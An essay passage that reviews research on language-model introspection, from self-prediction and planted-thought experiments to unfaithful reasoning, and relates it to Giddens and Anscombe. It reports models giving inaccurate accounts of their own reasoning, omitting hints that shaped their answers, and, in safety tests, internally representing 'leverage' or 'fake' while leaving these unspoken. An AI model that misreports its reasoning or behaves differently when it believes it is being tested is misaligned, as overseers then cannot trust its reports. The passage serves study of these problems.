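Researchers have proposed three main tests for a genuine self-report. The report should be accurate. The state it describes should cause it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The system should also have better access to that state than an outsider. A model that prints "I am a language model" passes the first test, but it may print this only because its developers trained it to.

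For a model's self-report to count as introspection, Comșa and Shanahan require it to be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes, but they don't require the model to have better access to that state than an outside observer. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Gemini, run at a low temperature, could not read the setting but correctly inferred that it was low from its consistent and unadventurous recent answers. They count this as minimal introspection because the setting affected the text and the text led to the estimate.

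*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a self-report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. Suppose someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can accurately report her fever, which caused the reading, but she has not introspected, because anyone could read the thermometer. The paper proposes that an AI system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is sensible because an engineer with enough time can measure any state of a network.

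Song and colleagues then tested four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures in a video game. The models nearly always judged their temperature high after a crazy sentence, and judged it low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second study, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence. This counts against the example more than against Comșa and Shanahan's definition, since estimates that are right only by chance also fail their test.

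Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adds a requirement that resembles Anscombe's. The state must affect the report inside the model, not through text the model has already produced. A model that infers its temperature from its own sentences relies on evidence that a bystander could also use. Lindsey also requires the model to register the state as its own before describing it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a network so that it tends to print "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" because such answers begin that way, then add "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true in a way, but the model had not recognised anything about itself.

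### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can report facts about themselves that other models cannot learn from observing their behaviour. For example, they asked a model for the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would answer "Fuji", the correct response is "u". They trained Llama 70B to answer such questions about itself, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On tasks that were not in the training, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o, which is generally the more capable model. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama.

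Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer and then picks the letter. Čapek finds the letter b on his keyboard in a similar way, except that he has to move his fingers. A model can use this method to predict what it would do but not to explain why, and the method works only for short answers. The models did no better than a simple guess at naming the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. The owner of a letter agent would care much more about this weakness than about whether the agent can predict the second letter of its answer.

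Even the advantage with short answers has another possible explanation. A woman may predict her twin better than a stranger can because the twins are alike, without seeing into her twin's mind. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences between two models could similarly look like introspection. Van Duijn and colleagues report that, in that study, models' stated judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

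### Describing what training put there

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways without describing the behaviour to them. A model that had learned to choose the riskier of two gambles later described itself as risk-seeking, and one that had learned to write insecure code said its code was insecure. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments with open models. They also used a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a chosen word. After a very small change to a single layer of the network, the models correctly described their tendency in all their answers about gambling, 85 per cent of those about code, and 66 or 56 per cent of those about the game, depending on the word.

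Bozoukov and colleagues then added one fixed pattern to the network's internal activity without changing its weights. This produced about as many correct self-descriptions as before. The patterns for gambling and for code had almost nothing in common, and neither did much to produce correct descriptions in the other setting. The researchers suggest that the models may be adopting narrow "self-aware personas" rather than developing a general awareness of themselves.

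A single pattern that pushes the network towards risk may affect both which gamble it picks and how it completes a sentence about its preferences. The network's description of its preferences would then be accurate and would change if the pattern changed, but the network would not need to examine its choices or anything that represents them.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could give more detailed reports. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Every option had five features, such as ceiling height, and each feature had a random weight from −100 to 100. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. Then they started a fresh conversation and asked the models how heavily they were weighting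 each feature. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that guided their choices, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original model, without the training | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After practice in reporting other characters' weights | .74 | .75 |
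| Weights nobody had taught, before practice | .46 | .40 |
| Weights nobody had taught, after practice | .71 | .70 |

The models couldn't have used common sense to report their random weights, because a model trained to choose as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, which were not in the conversation. Plunkett and colleagues still do not claim that the models introspect, since training on the choices might also have taught them to give matching descriptions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that an observer can estimate such weights by watching enough choices, so the model has an advantage only over someone who sees a single conversation.

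The experiment also shows that such reports need to involve very little of a self. The models reported the weights they used when playing Macbeth, and then when playing Thor buying a refrigerator. These weights were facts about the models' own processing, but the "I" in the Macbeth answers referred to Macbeth, if it referred to anyone.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey's experiments test causation more directly, because they change the model's internal state and leave the question the same. He found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording a model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before using the word, because otherwise it could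 have got the idea from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. It never reported a planted thought in 100 trials without one. The patterns did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it agreeable. When Lindsey planted "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm, so the pattern had affected its words but not its report about itself.

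It is unclear how much information the model had about what it detected. It also reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with random patterns, which stand for no particular word, though only when the patterns were stronger. The conclusion in the title of a follow-up, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), would fit a mechanism that registers that something is unusual but not what it is. Lindsey had already suggested an anomaly detector as one simple explanation.

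Later work strengthens the causal claim. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) moved the planted pattern while keeping the visible text the same, and identified parts of the network that influence whether the model reports a disturbance and where it locates it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that parts involved in detecting anomalies also help a specially trained model report signals that arise in it naturally. This partly answers the worry that planted thoughts are too artificial to tell us much. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), plausibly concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

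### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey's experiment on unintended words comes closest to the question of intention. He asked a model which word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but wrote the answer for it, for example "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It accepted the word as its own more often if he had planted the pattern for "bread" in its activity before the forced answer. Planting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect. So the model relied partly on a trace of what it had been about to say, which Lindsey had faked, and not only on how odd "bread" looked when it reread the conversation.

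It is unclear whether that trace is an intention. Lindsey treats it as the model's prediction of its next word, and notes that the model also outputs the word it predicts. This resembles Velleman's early view that intentions are self-fulfilling expectations. But Velleman also required these expectations to represent themselves as self-fulfilling, and the experiment does not show that the model's predictions do.

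When the model accepted "bread", it also made up a reason for having thought of it. People do much the same. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice. The participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the remaining cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had.

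Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without intending to deceive. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right 40 per cent of the time and the pair on the far left 12 per cent. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

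People can also be fairly accurate about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which people's reports of how they weighted features correlated with their choices at about .80, slightly higher than the correlation for the trained models. Even the shoppers, who were wrong about why they chose one pair of stockings over the others, chose it on purpose and knew that they were choosing. So we cannot conclude that a model has no intentions merely because it explains itself badly.

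### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025 a group at Anthropic that included Lindsey traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given 36 + 59, the network works along two paths at once:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Suppose it puts the sum somewhere from 88 to 97.
2. The other path looks only at the last digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
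3. The network combines the results. Only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

The rough path does not have to be precise, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The network also does not carry a 1 from the units to the tens. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

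This explanation fails all three tests. It is right that the 6 and the 9 matter, but wrong about how the network found the tens. The model would presumably have produced the same explanation if it had used some other method, because it had learned the explanation from texts about arithmetic. Anyone who remembers primary school could have given the same answer without knowing anything about the network. The researchers learned more about the network's method than the model could report, although they had to build a simplified copy of the network to do so.

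The model could still correctly report that it had added 36 and 59, but it misdescribed the steps, as skilled typists do when they try to say where the keys are. A typist who can't place a letter can leave the space blank or admit that she is guessing, whereas the model had a ready-made description of how people add and presented it as what it had just done. If the researchers had asked it to show its working before giving the answer, it might really have carried the 1, because each line it writes becomes part of its input for the next.

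Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may omit what led them to the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and they justified the choice on other grounds. The researchers checked 426 of these explanations and found one that mentioned the pattern.

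Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did a similar study in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions and checked whether the models mentioned them. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that studies like Chen's measure which reasons models volunteer, not which reasons they could give if asked. A person asked to justify an answer may likewise leave out that she glanced at her neighbour's paper until someone asks about it. So these results don't show that the models would fail if asked to explain their answers, though the addition example is a failure of that kind.

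### Giddens's layers in a language model

Giddens allowed that the reasons people give can differ from those that guide their conduct, and his distinction between practical and discursive consciousness suggests one way this could happen. A person who can't put into words what guided her may instead give a reason that she can articulate. The model that adds by one method and describes another seems to fit this pattern. Recent research makes it possible to ask whether models contain anything like Giddens's two layers.

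Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words. For each word, they found the pattern that, on average, most directly raises the chance of the model producing that word immediately or later. To do this, they took the derivative of the network's final activity with respect to its activity at an earlier layer and averaged it over a thousand texts, which gives the average effect of a small change at that layer. They could then read the network's activity at any moment as a short list of words.

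The lists often contain words that the model never writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, its lists included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the question or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns behind such words, the model could still write fluently and parse what it read, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They conclude that a small set of representations, which the model can report and reason with, sits on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing.

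They compare this arrangement with theories of conscious access in the brain. It also resembles Giddens's account, though they don't make that comparison. The model, like most speakers, seems to process grammar mostly outside the part that is available for speech.

But discursive consciousness requires being able to talk about one's own conduct, which is much more than being ready to say a word. "Halfway" concerns the model's progress through its task, but most of the other examples concern the world, as when the model reads some code and has "bug" on its list. A model with "bread" on its list can say "bread", but it may not be able to say that it was about to say "bread".

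The analogy fits practical consciousness less well, because practical consciousness consists of things people *know*. Giddens would not have included the workings of the retina in it. A model's automatic processing includes everything the method does not pick out, from working out how to be polite to a landlord to counting the characters in a line. Some of this may be know-how, and some is only machinery. Blunden's complaint that practical consciousness is a catch-all applies even more strongly to this category. The method also finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it misses some things the model could say.

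Plunkett's models seem to support Giddens's view that training can shift the boundary between practical and discursive knowledge, because practice made them better at reporting weights. But it is unclear whether practice gave them access to something they already used or taught them a separate way to produce the right numbers. A language teacher who learns the rule for ordering adjectives can at least check it against what she would naturally say.

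In safety tests, the lists of unspoken words sometimes included "leverage", or "fake" when the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, but its visible answer mentioned neither idea. The model was ready to say these things but did not, so they look like neither practical knowledge nor repressed wishes. In a person we would call them unspoken thoughts, which belong to discursive consciousness, since Giddens's competent speakers can also keep quiet or lie.

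The most surprising result comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who trained a model to state certain ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train it to behave differently, but its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new patterns from its activity. Dreyfus had called it a category mistake to suppose that an ability to explain oneself is at work when nobody is asking. In this model, at least, learning what to say when asked also affected behaviour at other times. The experiment doesn't show that people work the same way, and it comes from the company that makes the model, but it makes McDowell's view easier to believe.

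### When "I intend to" means something

Fenoglio accepts that models may report their own states reliably but denies that such reports are commitments. However, when the typist mutters "I intend to offer him Monday" to herself, she expresses an intention without making a promise.

The tests for introspection do not quite fit the letter agent's sentence either. They treat it as a description of a state that already existed, whereas practical knowledge, like Anscombe's shopping list, sets a standard for what the agent does. The sentence could work like such a list, because the harness returns it to the model as part of the next prompt. Lindsey is right to exclude effects that pass through a model's own text when testing for introspection, but an intention can legitimately take effect this way, as it does when people write themselves notes.

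Suppose the agent's owner changes "Monday" to "Tuesday" in the saved sentence, when both days are free. If the email still offers Monday, the sentence played no part in what the agent did, though it might have described a plan held elsewhere in the network. If the email offers Tuesday, the sentence was guiding the agent. If the agent drafts an email offering Wednesday, notices the mismatch and corrects the draft, it is treating the sentence as the man in the shop treats his list. An agent that instead changed the sentence to "Wednesday" would be more like the detective correcting his record of what the man bought.

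The sentence also has to be about the right agent. The same model could print "I intend to offer him Monday" in a chat window with no access to email. Its internal activity might be nearly the same as when it has access, and it might even report that activity accurately. But in the chat window it couldn't send the email. To say truly what it is going to do, the model would have to know which tools it has as well as what is going on inside it.
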